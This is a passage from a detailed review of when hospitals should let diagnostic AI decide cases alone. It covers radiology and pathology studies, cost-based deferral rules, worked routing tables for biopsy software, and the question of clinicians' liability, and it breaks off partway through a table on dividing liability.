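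### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and software

Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average gain was small and could easily be due to chance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence on this arrangement from 227 professional radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, sometimes with the software's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The standard for a right answer was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

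The software had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions changed the radiologists' estimates but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the software was confident that a finding was absent, and reduced it when the software was unsure. Access to clinical history, which the software did not have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the software lacked, and an ideal combination of their estimates with the software's would have had an AUROC of 0.88.

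Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of the finding, and the software estimates 40% because of the same shadow. If she treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight, her estimate would rise to about 62%. Giving the prediction little weight limits this error but also makes less use of the software's good predictions.

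The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, based on the software's prediction and a cost of $10 per radiologist's reading. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the software should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The software would still decide the other 49%, because radiologists did no better than the software on those cases, even with its help.

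This is a calculation from experimental data, and nobody has run the policy in a hospital. It also treats one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist examines the whole X-ray. If someone still has to look for broken ribs and misplaced tubes, letting the software decide about opacity saves little time. Radiologists who know that the software has taken the clear cases may also read the remaining ones differently. A department whose radiologists outperform the software, as 22% did, would have much less reason to delegate.

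### Algorithms alone against physicians

Newer systems do far more of a doctor's work than identifying one finding on an X-ray. MIRA, developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg, orders tests and plans treatment inside a simulated hospital record, choosing from more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, it correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

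MIRA was therefore wrong in about 38 cases. If its errors were independent of the physicians' errors, a physician would have been right in about 30 of those cases and wrong in about 60 that MIRA got right. A reviewer would have to correct MIRA in most of the 30 and accept its answer in nearly all of the 60, which the pooled studies suggest is difficult.

Other comparisons published in 2026 also favour AI:

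- Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes a test of Google's AMIE against 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each covering several visits. AMIE matched the physicians on treatment and choice of tests, and sometimes outperformed them.
- Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. It also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, as International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports, though this too was a simulation.
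- A reasoning model from OpenAI outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency department records from a Boston hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). The researchers gave the model and the physicians only what the record contained at each stage.

Simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. In the MIRA study, the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what was wrong. A summary may therefore omit false leads and emphasise the symptoms that turned out to matter. Real patients forget symptoms, hide them or describe them badly. The cases also covered only eight diagnoses, while an emergency department sees hundreds of conditions and many people with nothing serious.

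Using real records solves only part of this problem. A doctor or nurse had already examined each Boston patient, chosen what to ask and typed the findings, so the model did not work entirely alone. It also had no images, sounds or non-verbal cues. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had been in hospital for a month.

However, AI can probably do more now than these studies show, because MIRA and AMIE ran on models that were already outdated at publication. A newer model may well make fewer diagnostic errors, but it would still need testing with patients who give incomplete answers.

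### The argument for full delegation

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. If AI alone is consistently better than people at a task, they argue, a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. They also expect physicians to lose skill as they rely on AI, which would make their corrections less useful over time.

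Some of the differences they cite are large. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time and primary care physicians 37%. If differences of this size held for ordinary patients, requiring a physician's approval could harm many of them.

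However, almost all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the essay dismisses it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but it leaves the essay relying on fewer studies. Two of the essay's four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care. One is the chief executive of an AI clinic company, and the other is an investor in it.

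A whole specialty is probably too broad for this decision, because the software may be better than the local radiologists at one finding and worse at another. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where its authors think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. But Agarwal and colleagues found that software beat most radiologists on two chest findings, and that few cases should go to a radiologist and the software together.

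Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps of care does not guarantee better care, and cites the Kenyan trial, where notes improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. This is a good reason to demand outcome data before delegating. But officers in that trial often rejected good advice, so the trial doesn't show how patients would have fared if the software had decided alone.

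### The argument for a clinician on every decision

In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Under an AMA framework described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, physicians are responsible for making decisions fit each patient's goals and circumstances. Doctors have a professional and financial interest in keeping this role, and investors have an interest in replacing it.

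The AMA's position allows more delegation than the June policy suggests. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises October guidance under which AI can be given clinical authority based on evidence, and oversight can change with performance. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes an AMA proposal to let hospitals bill for analyses that software performs without a physician. In those cases, a doctor could still make the final decision but would no longer do the analysis.

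Another argument concerns respect for patients. Someone with a serious diagnosis may want to know how the doctor reached it, and an explanation can help patients weigh side effects or persevere with an unpleasant treatment. If opaque software chose the treatment, the doctor can only pass on its conclusion. The software may also have ranked the options by priorities the patient doesn't share, such as living longer even if it means more suffering. On this view, doctors should use such software only for patients in desperate need, or when they can confirm its answer independently.

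A common objection to this argument is that doctors already prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it works. They can still tell patients how often it works and what side effects to expect. A hospital could provide similar information about a well-tested algorithm. The argument therefore seems weaker against software that detects a disease, especially if a doctor can point to the signs on a scan, than against software that chooses between treatments. It also applies to some decision support, since a doctor who follows advice she can't explain has the same problem.

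Fairness is also a concern. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will become medicine's "economy class", and the Hindustan Times article warns India against reserving it for people who can't afford a doctor. Software alone may still be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise see nobody, but that doesn't justify withdrawing doctors from a hospital that already has them.

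### Conditions that favour delegation

The pooled studies suggest that requiring doctors to review every case can lower accuracy, but the simulations don't justify handing over all of a doctor's work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol favour a middle course, in which radiologists and AI do different tasks instead of working on the same ones together. Whether a task is suitable for delegation depends mainly on the following conditions.

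**The task is narrow.** A hospital can test an algorithm thoroughly only if it can list the kinds of cases the algorithm will be used on. IDx-DR checks for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, which damages the back of the eye. According to the AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, it was the first AI system the FDA cleared to make a diagnosis without a specialist's review. By contrast, a hospital could not test most combinations of MIRA's 85,000 options.

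**Someone can check the result.** An eye specialist can re-read a sample of the retinal photographs, including those the software classified as normal. But doctors can rarely check a prediction that leads them to withdraw life support, as in the earlier example of coma patients.

**Delegation is easier to justify when errors are reversible.** Suppose an algorithm alone makes 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, and a clinician's review would reduce that to 12. If every error causes lasting harm, delegation harms 8 more patients. If ordinary follow-up corrects three-quarters of the errors in time, delegation harms only 2 more, and the clinician might prevent more harm by spending her time elsewhere. Limits on the algorithm can also reduce the size of an error. The FDA cleared UpDoc in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes, but clinicians set the targets and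 limits, and the software can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

**Delegation is more suitable when the decision depends little on the patient's values or wider history.** Cohen gives the example of a hospital patient with a large mass in the lung. The software may estimate the risk of cancer well, but whether to do a biopsy now also depends on whether the patient accepts invasive procedures and tends to miss follow-up visits. If this information isn't in the record, the software has to decide without it.

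**Review adds little.** Suppose that, in a group of low-risk cases, the algorithm is right 99% of the time, the clinician alone is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the algorithm would be wrong and the clinician right in 9.5, and the algorithm would be right and the clinician wrong in 49.5. At the CORA study's rates (c = 0.64 and m = 0.35), review would prevent about 6 errors and introduce about 18.

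Review could still be worthwhile in that example if the errors it prevented were, on average, at least three times as harmful as those it introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about rare but very harmful errors. The rates could also be quite different in practice, because a clinician who sees the algorithm get nearly every case right may start approving everything. Both c and m would then approach 1, and her review would take time without changing any decisions.

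The table applies the middle three conditions to four decisions. It leaves out narrowness, which depends on the product, and the value of review, which has to be measured locally.

| Decision | Can someone check it? | Can someone undo an error? | Does it depend on values or wider history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a retinal photograph shows diabetic damage | Yes, by re-reading the photograph | Often, if the next screening comes before sight is lost | Very little |
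| Changing an insulin dose within set limits | Yes, from later glucose readings | Usually, but very low blood sugar can be dangerous within hours | Somewhat, so a clinician sets the target |
| Whether to biopsy a lung mass now | Partly, since patients without a biopsy have no tissue result | No, if the biopsy causes an injury or a delay lets cancer spread | Heavily |
| Whether to withdraw life support | Rarely | No | Heavily |

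Many tasks meet the conditions for some patients but not others. In Utah's pilot, a wrongly renewed prescription is often easy to stop, and a pharmacist or doctor can check it against the record. But a new kidney problem or a drug from another clinic could make the renewed medicine dangerous before anyone notices. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger for a patient on a stable dose with recent blood tests than for one who has just left hospital with three new medicines.

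## Writing the rules that route each case

Delegation criteria are written rules that determine whether each case goes to the algorithm, the clinician, or both. "Let the software handle the easy cases" is too vague, because laboratory staff couldn't use it to decide what to do with a slide from a transplant patient, a blurred image, or a result that contradicts what another doctor saw.

### The deferral rule

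The basic rule compares costs. The algorithm should decide a case when:

**expected cost of the algorithm's error < expected cost of the clinician's error + cost of review**

The expected harm from an error is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The burden of review is the clinician's time plus any harm to other patients who wait longer because of it.

Suppose software has classified a tissue slide as normal, and the hospital must choose between accepting that result and having a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) read the slide. In this example, a missed disease costs $10,000, a false alarm costs $200 and a reading costs $15. The pathologist misses 5% of diseased slides and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy ones.

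| Chance that the slide contains disease | Algorithm decides | Pathologist decides, including review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | $19.50 |
| 0.2% | $20 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $24 |

The software should therefore decide only when the chance of disease is below about 0.2%. This limit depends heavily on the harm assigned to a miss. If the average miss cost only $1,200, because many missed abnormalities were harmless, the limit would rise to about 1.7%.

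A hospital can add a third option, a clinician who sees the algorithm's advice, and choose whichever of the three costs least. Advice doesn't necessarily make review faster. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) found that clinicians took longer on average to read chest X-rays with the software's predictions than without them.

Nobody knows the exact chance of disease for one patient, so in practice the rule applies to groups of cases with similar scores and circumstances. The methods below differ mainly in how they form those groups.

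### Learning when to defer

The simplest method lets the algorithm decide when its confidence score is high and sends all other cases to a clinician. This ignores how well the clinician would do, and a case that is hard for the algorithm may be even harder for the clinician. Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag developed in an influential 2020 paper, uses past cases to train a model that predicts whether the algorithm or the clinician would do better. In the two-stage version, only this routing model is trained, and the diagnostic algorithm stays as it is. That suits hospitals, which usually can't retrain a supplier's product.

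CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a two-stage system from Google researchers and others. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe how it works:

1. Collect past cases with three facts about each: the algorithm's score, the clinician's decision without the algorithm, and the true diagnosis.
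2. Estimate how often the algorithm and the clinician are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease.
3. Choose how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity, then defer at the scores where the clinician has the advantage.

When there are few past cases, many cut-offs fit them equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. The smoothing made a difference with fewer than about 1,000 past cases, but hardly any with large samples.

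CoDoC deferred to the usual two readers when it did not use the algorithm's result. On past mammograms from 25,856 British women, this would have cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7, while finding about as many cancers.

In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved specificity for three of five commercial products that read chest X-rays, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but didn't help the two most accurate ones. To find out whether any rule based on confidence could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which would normally invalidate the test. Even then it gained almost nothing, because the products' confidence scores didn't identify cases in which the radiologists did better. A hospital can run the same check on its silent-mode data before it spends money on a routing system.

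A later method can also show advice to the clinician. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested it on 324 chest X-rays. The algorithm alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with advice were each right about 92% of the time. Routing cases between the algorithm and unaided radiologists did not improve accuracy, but routing them among all three options raised it to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to radiologists.

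That gain is surprisingly large for so few images, and the researchers had to pool readings from different radiologists, so the result needs confirming. Still, the routing model did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question, without the image or the algorithm's output. A short list of written rules, one for each finding, might work as well as a trained model, and staff could read and challenge the rules.

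### Decision referral in mammography

Decision referral uses two thresholds on the algorithm's score. Below the lower one, the software classifies the mammogram as normal. Above the upper one, it warns a radiologist who has judged the mammogram normal. The radiologist reads everything in between without seeing the software's opinion. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with past mammograms from German screening sites. These are the results at two sites that had not supplied training data:

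| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Algorithm alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, clearing the most | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, clearing the fewest | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

The algorithm was less accurate than the radiologist overall, yet the main setting improved on both. Delegation depends on how accurate the algorithm is on the cases left to it, and this one was very accurate at the extremes of its scale.

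The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it couldn't count any that both the radiologists and the software had missed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later version of the software in live use in Germany. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, and some used it mostly for those it had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

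Radiologists accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48%), compared with 100% in the simulation. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also still read the examinations tagged as normal, so the software served as decision support. Among about 155,000 such examinations, they found 20 cancers that full delegation would have missed. Full delegation would have removed 59% of examinations but only about 46% of reading time, because radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal faster (39 seconds on average, against 67 for the rest).

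### Six factors and three routes

An algorithm can be the wrong choice for a decision with serious consequences even when its confidence score is high. CoDoC routes cases by that score alone, so it could let software issue a cancer diagnosis that no doctor has seen. MASAI avoided this because its sorting of mammograms changed the number of readers but always left at least one. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes broader criteria for choosing among three routes: AI only, clinician only, and clinician and AI together.

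Developers and clinicians first ask whether the task is suitable. Reading images usually is, because it depends less on context than treating an intensive care patient whose condition changes by the hour. They then define the task exactly, including the type of input, the possible outputs and the patients it covers. Finally, they consider the other five factors together, revisiting each one as they write the rules.

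One example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the colon and rectum. It could save a lot of work, since 30–40% of these samples are normal.

| Factor | What the team needs to find out | Answer for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What goes in, what comes out, and for which patients? | Stained bowel slides from adults, sorted into normal or one of four abnormal categories |
| Clinical context | What does the clinician know that the software doesn't? | Transplant history and what the endoscopist saw |
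| Criticality | Which outputs matter most to the patient? | Possible cancer, and any "normal" that might be false |
| AI confidence | Does a higher score mean a more accurate result? | Yes, if tests confirm it, so set a threshold |
| AI failure modes | Which cases within its scope does the software get wrong? | Possibly spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that barely changes the tissue |
| Human failure modes | Where do clinicians go wrong, so that advice might help? | Not used, because these cases are too varied and poorly defined |

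### One biopsy through every branch

Suppose a biopsy arrives from an adult's colon. The slide goes straight to a pathologist if the patient has had a transplant and the doctor suspects graft-versus-host disease, in which donor immune cells attack the patient's body. This disease is too rare for COBIx to have learned it. The slide also goes straight to a pathologist if the doctor suspects something COBIx is known to miss, such as spirochaetosis.

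The remaining slides go through a quality check. Those that are out of focus or folded, or that contain too little colon tissue, go to a pathologist alone. COBIx classifies the rest and gives each a confidence score, which leads to one of four outcomes:

- *Not confident.* A pathologist reads the slide and can ask to see the prediction.
- *Confident abnormal.* A pathologist reads it with the software's output, starting with the urgent categories. Even a small area that looks like cancer puts the whole slide in this group.
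- *Confident normal, normal endoscopy.* The software issues the report and no pathologist reads the slide.
- *Confident normal, abnormal endoscopy.* A pathologist reads the slide.

The last rule treats the two groups of normal slides differently, even though the software's confidence score is the same for both, because that score reflects only the slide. The endoscopist has seen the bowel itself through a camera. If she saw inflammation or a growth, disease was more likely before anyone examined the tissue, so the same "normal" result is more likely to be wrong. A false "normal" is also the most harmful error here, because the patient may go without treatment or follow-up.

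Jia and colleagues describe how COBIx could work but give no results from using these rules. Two of them founded the company Histofy and a third sometimes works for it, so an independent test would be especially useful.

### Counting the results for 10,000 biopsies

An invented example shows how much difference the endoscopy rule might make. Suppose 10,000 slides have passed the scope and quality checks, and 4,200 of them are diseased. The software can release slides when it is at least 90% or at least 98% confident that they are healthy. In each confidence group, the endoscopy was abnormal for 20% of the healthy slides and 60% of the diseased ones. Pathologists spend two minutes on a healthy slide and five on a diseased one, so reading all 10,000 would take them 543 hours.

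| Rule for release | Slides released | Diseased slides among them | Pathologist hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 5,150 | 150 | 179 (33%) |
| 90% confidence and normal endoscopy | 4,060 | 60 | 138 (25%) |
| 98% confidence | 3,550 | 50 | 121 (22%) |
| 98% confidence and normal endoscopy | 2,820 | 20 | 95 (17%) |

With the higher threshold, the endoscopy rule sends 730 more slides to pathologists, who can find disease in 30 of them. Reading the extra slides takes about 26 hours, or 52 minutes for each diseased slide. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm missing those 30 would do.

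Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* for IGUANA, the published algorithm that Jia and colleagues cite as the basis of COBIx. IGUANA missed 220 (10.4%) of the abnormal slides in the test. Doctors could assess the full consequences for 129 patients and judged that 114 would have come to no harm, often because another biopsy revealed the disease or because the endoscopist had already removed a harmless polyp. One patient, who had a rare cancer, would have suffered major harm.

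If about 12% of misses cause harm that costs $10,000 and the rest cost nothing, the average miss costs about $1,200. The deferral rule then sets the limit at a 1.7% chance of disease, as calculated earlier. Only one group of slides falls below it:

| Software's confidence in "normal" | Normal endoscopy | Abnormal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 0.7% diseased | 4.1% diseased |
| 90% to 98% | 3.2% diseased | 16.7% diseased |

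The hospital should therefore release a slide only if confidence is at least 98% and the endoscopy was normal. Using averages would have led to a worse choice, because the 90% threshold with the endoscopy rule releases 1,240 slides that a pathologist should read. The safest slides bring the share of diseased slides among all those released down to 1.5%, which looks acceptable. If every miss cost $10,000, the limit would be 0.2% and the hospital shouldn't release any of these groups.

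### Where routing rules go wrong

**Overconfident scores.** Neural networks often report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. If slides that deserved a score of 90% received 98%, the hospital in the example would release 60 diseased slides instead of the 20 it expected under the strict rule. It would also release 4,060 slides in total instead of 2,820, so staff can treat an unexpectedly high release rate as a warning, even without knowing any true diagnoses.

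Good average calibration doesn't rule this out for a particular disease. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that uneven calibration can make deferral harmful for under-represented conditions even when the overall error looks small. If ten patients with the same rare disease were all wrongly cleared, that would lower the accuracy of 2,820 released slides by only about a third of a percentage point.

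A rule that sends suspected spirochaetosis to a pathologist works only if someone suspects the disease. Many known failures are even harder to turn into rules. IGUANA often missed one unusual type of polyp, but nobody can route a slide by the type of polyp before making the diagnosis. The rule has to use something staff know beforehand, such as whether the endoscopist saw a polyp.

Of the 218 missed slides that Evans and colleagues could review, 60 showed definite or possible polyps. The endoscopy rule should catch most of these, because an endoscopist would probably have seen them. But 21 slides showed microscopic colitis, an inflammation that causes watery diarrhoea and usually isn't visible through an endoscope. It accounted for 5 of the 15 cases in which a miss would have caused harm. COBIx's rules would miss many of these patients, so the hospital needs another rule based on symptoms.

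**Some clinicians misread a deferral.** CoDoC's calculations assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. The software gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it hid all of its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

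Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time when they saw the deferral message, compared with 31% when they had no software. Before starting, they had confirmed that the software could defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. Some may still have taken a deferral to mean nothing was wrong, or have focused on the predictions they could see. Clinicians were 55% accurate when the software hid its wrong predictions and 50% accurate when it showed them, but 62% accurate when they worked alone.

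Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. A hospital could also show either all of the predictions for a case or none of them. If the software defers, the screen can display a notice that it has not assessed the patient or ruled out any diagnosis.

If clinicians have to request a prediction, many may never do so. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that busy clinicians are often reluctant to spend time interacting with AI systems.

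**The remaining caseload is harder.** Under the strict rule in the example, the software releases 28% of the slides but saves only 17% of the hours, because the slides it releases are quicker to read. The proportion of diseased slides among those that pathologists still read rises from 42% to 58%. Cutting staff by 28% would leave the department understaffed.

Jia and colleagues also worry about training, since pathologists learn what normal tissue looks like by reading many normal slides. Someone who mostly sees disease may begin to overdiagnose. A department could give trainees a regular supply of released slides, although that would use up some of the time saved.

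### Devices that already decide alone

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, the software for diabetic eye disease mentioned in the previous section, for autonomous use in 2018, so Jia and colleagues were wrong to write in March 2025 that no device had been approved for such use. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, EyeArt, another system for the same disease, received clearance in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three pivotal studies of a third system, AEYE-DS. Many of these researchers work for its manufacturer.

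The claim was wrong for chest X-rays too. In 2022, Oxipit announced that its ChestLink software had received a CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The mark allows sale in Europe. Jia and colleagues themselves discuss a study of this approach in NHS hospitals, in which software reports the X-rays it is confident are normal and sends the rest through the usual workflow. They object that this approach wastes the software's ability to find abnormalities that radiologists miss.

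IDx-DR has simple routing rules. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* limits it to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, specifies one model of camera, and states that the device does not detect other eye diseases. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that, if the images are good enough, the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the screening in 12 months.

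The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people and reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. About one in eight people with the disease would therefore have been told to come back in a year. That miss rate may be acceptable for a disease that usually progresses slowly, but only if patients return. It would be much harder to accept for cancer.

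These approvals don't fully answer Jia and colleagues' concern about regulation. A manufacturer can write IDx-DR's rules alone, but rules based on transplant history or endoscopy reports depend on each hospital's records. Regulators would have to let each hospital help write those rules.

### A completed routing specification

The table shows how a hospital might fill in the rules for the biopsy software. They apply to one named version. If the supplier changes it, the hospital stops using the rules until it has tested the new version. Staff route all of a patient's slides together, so one abnormal biopsy sends them all to a pathologist. Staff work down the table and stop at the first condition that applies. If an answer is missing, they send the case to a pathologist.

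| Check | Condition | Source | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is under 18, or the sample is not a colon or rectal biopsy with the standard stain | Request form and laboratory record | Pathologist alone |
| 2 | The patient has had a transplant, has long-lasting watery diarrhoea, or may have a disease on the hospital's list of known software failures | Request form | Pathologist alone |
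| 3 | Any slide is blurred, folded or short of colon tissue | Software's quality check | Pathologist alone |
| 4 | The software is at least 98% confident that any slide is abnormal | Software | Pathologist with the software's output, urgent categories first |
| 5 | The software is less than 98% confident about any slide | Software | Pathologist, who can see the prediction after recording a diagnosis |
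| 6 | The endoscopist saw anything abnormal | Endoscopy report | Pathologist, who sees the endoscopy report and can see the prediction after recording a diagnosis |
| 7 | Every slide is confidently normal and the endoscopy was normal | Software and endoscopy report | Algorithm alone, which issues a "normal" report |

Staff can test the table on paper with a few difficult cases. For example, a 60-year-old woman with microscopic colitis might have a normal endoscopy and months of watery diarrhoea. Her case should go to a pathologist at check 2. But if her doctor wrote only "change in bowel habit" on the request form, it could reach check 7, where the software might clear it. The hospital therefore needs to add a compulsory yes-or-no question about watery diarrhoea to the form before it releases its first report.

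## Assigning responsibility and informing patients

Routing rules don't settle who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose the software reports the biopsy of the woman with microscopic colitis as "normal", no pathologist sees the slide, and she goes untreated for a year. Her doctor wrote only "change in bowel habit" on the form, the hospital chose the 98% threshold, and the supplier sold software that misses her disease. She could have a claim against any of the three. Before the software issues its first automatic report, the hospital should agree in writing who is responsible for each kind of failure, and decide what to tell patients.

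### The clinician as a liability sink

When software advises and a clinician decides, an injured patient will usually sue the clinician and her employer. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, argue that this can be unfair because the clinician can absorb the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. In their example, a doctor using software that recommends insulin may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgment. Yet under NHS England guidance, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

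In the experiments described earlier, wrong advice often led qualified physicians to abandon right answers. A doctor who followed bad advice may therefore have done what many competent colleagues would do. That could help her defend a negligence claim, which depends on what a reasonable doctor would have done, but the patient might then receive no compensation.

Suing the developer is harder. In England and Wales, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective, which is expensive when nobody can see how the software reached its answer. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under vicarious liability, an employer normally pays for its employee's negligence, but only after the employee is found to be at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career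 and private life even if she pays nothing, and that a developer who never pays for errors has less reason to prevent them.

### The case for a named clinician

One reply is that patients are safer when someone identifiable has final responsibility. Patients then know whom to question, and a regulator can stop a bad doctor from practising, whereas developers face no comparable professional regulation. A claim against a doctor and her employer also needs less technical evidence than one against a developer. If the law moved all liability to developers, some patients might wait years for compensation.

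This argument is good where clinicians can check the advice. Lawton and colleagues themselves think clinicians should accept liability more readily if the software shows the likely results of each treatment and leaves the choice to them and their patients. The argument is much weaker where the decision is delegated to the software. If a pathologist's name is put on a report she never saw, the patient has someone to sue, but the slide doesn't get a second look. She could reasonably answer for the routing rules and for the decision to keep using them, if she has the authority to change both.

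### A trial of responsibility statements

The case for a named clinician also assumes that responsibility makes people more careful. Liu and Wu tested this in a randomised trial, published in July 2026 as *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They gave 96 licensed physicians ten written cases each, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasoning, and could change their answer if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

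Three groups read a statement that divided responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt as they worked. In the "dynamic" group, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement.

| Responsibility statement | Right final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
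| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group's diagnostic accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, although the trial was too small to rule out a gain of up to 10 points. The equal-responsibility group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its wider gap between confidence and accuracy was statistically significant. Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians left some of the thinking to the AI, though the trial did not measure this.

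The equal and dynamic groups changed their answers at about the same rate, and more often than the other two groups. If the difference in accuracy is real, the dynamic group must have been better at recognising which advice to follow. The published results don't separate right advice from wrong advice, so they can't confirm this or supply values for c and m.

No physician in the trial could be sued, so it tested reminders about responsibility rather than liability itself. The dynamic group's reminders also came at a different moment, and a prompt to think again might work just as well without mentioning responsibility. The researchers posted their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but advised readers to be careful. Still, a prompt that appears only on disagreement is easy to add,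 and a hospital could test it on its own clinicians, though it might lose its effect once they have seen it hundreds of times.

### Ways to divide liability

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a simple division: the developer answers for a tool that correctly works alone, and the clinician answers for a tool that assists her. The main options are these:

| Who answers | When this makes sense | Main weakness |
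|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She had the information and time to judge the advice | She may take the blame for errors she couldn't detect |
| Hospital, for its employee | A clinician was negligent | It still requires a finding against the clinician |
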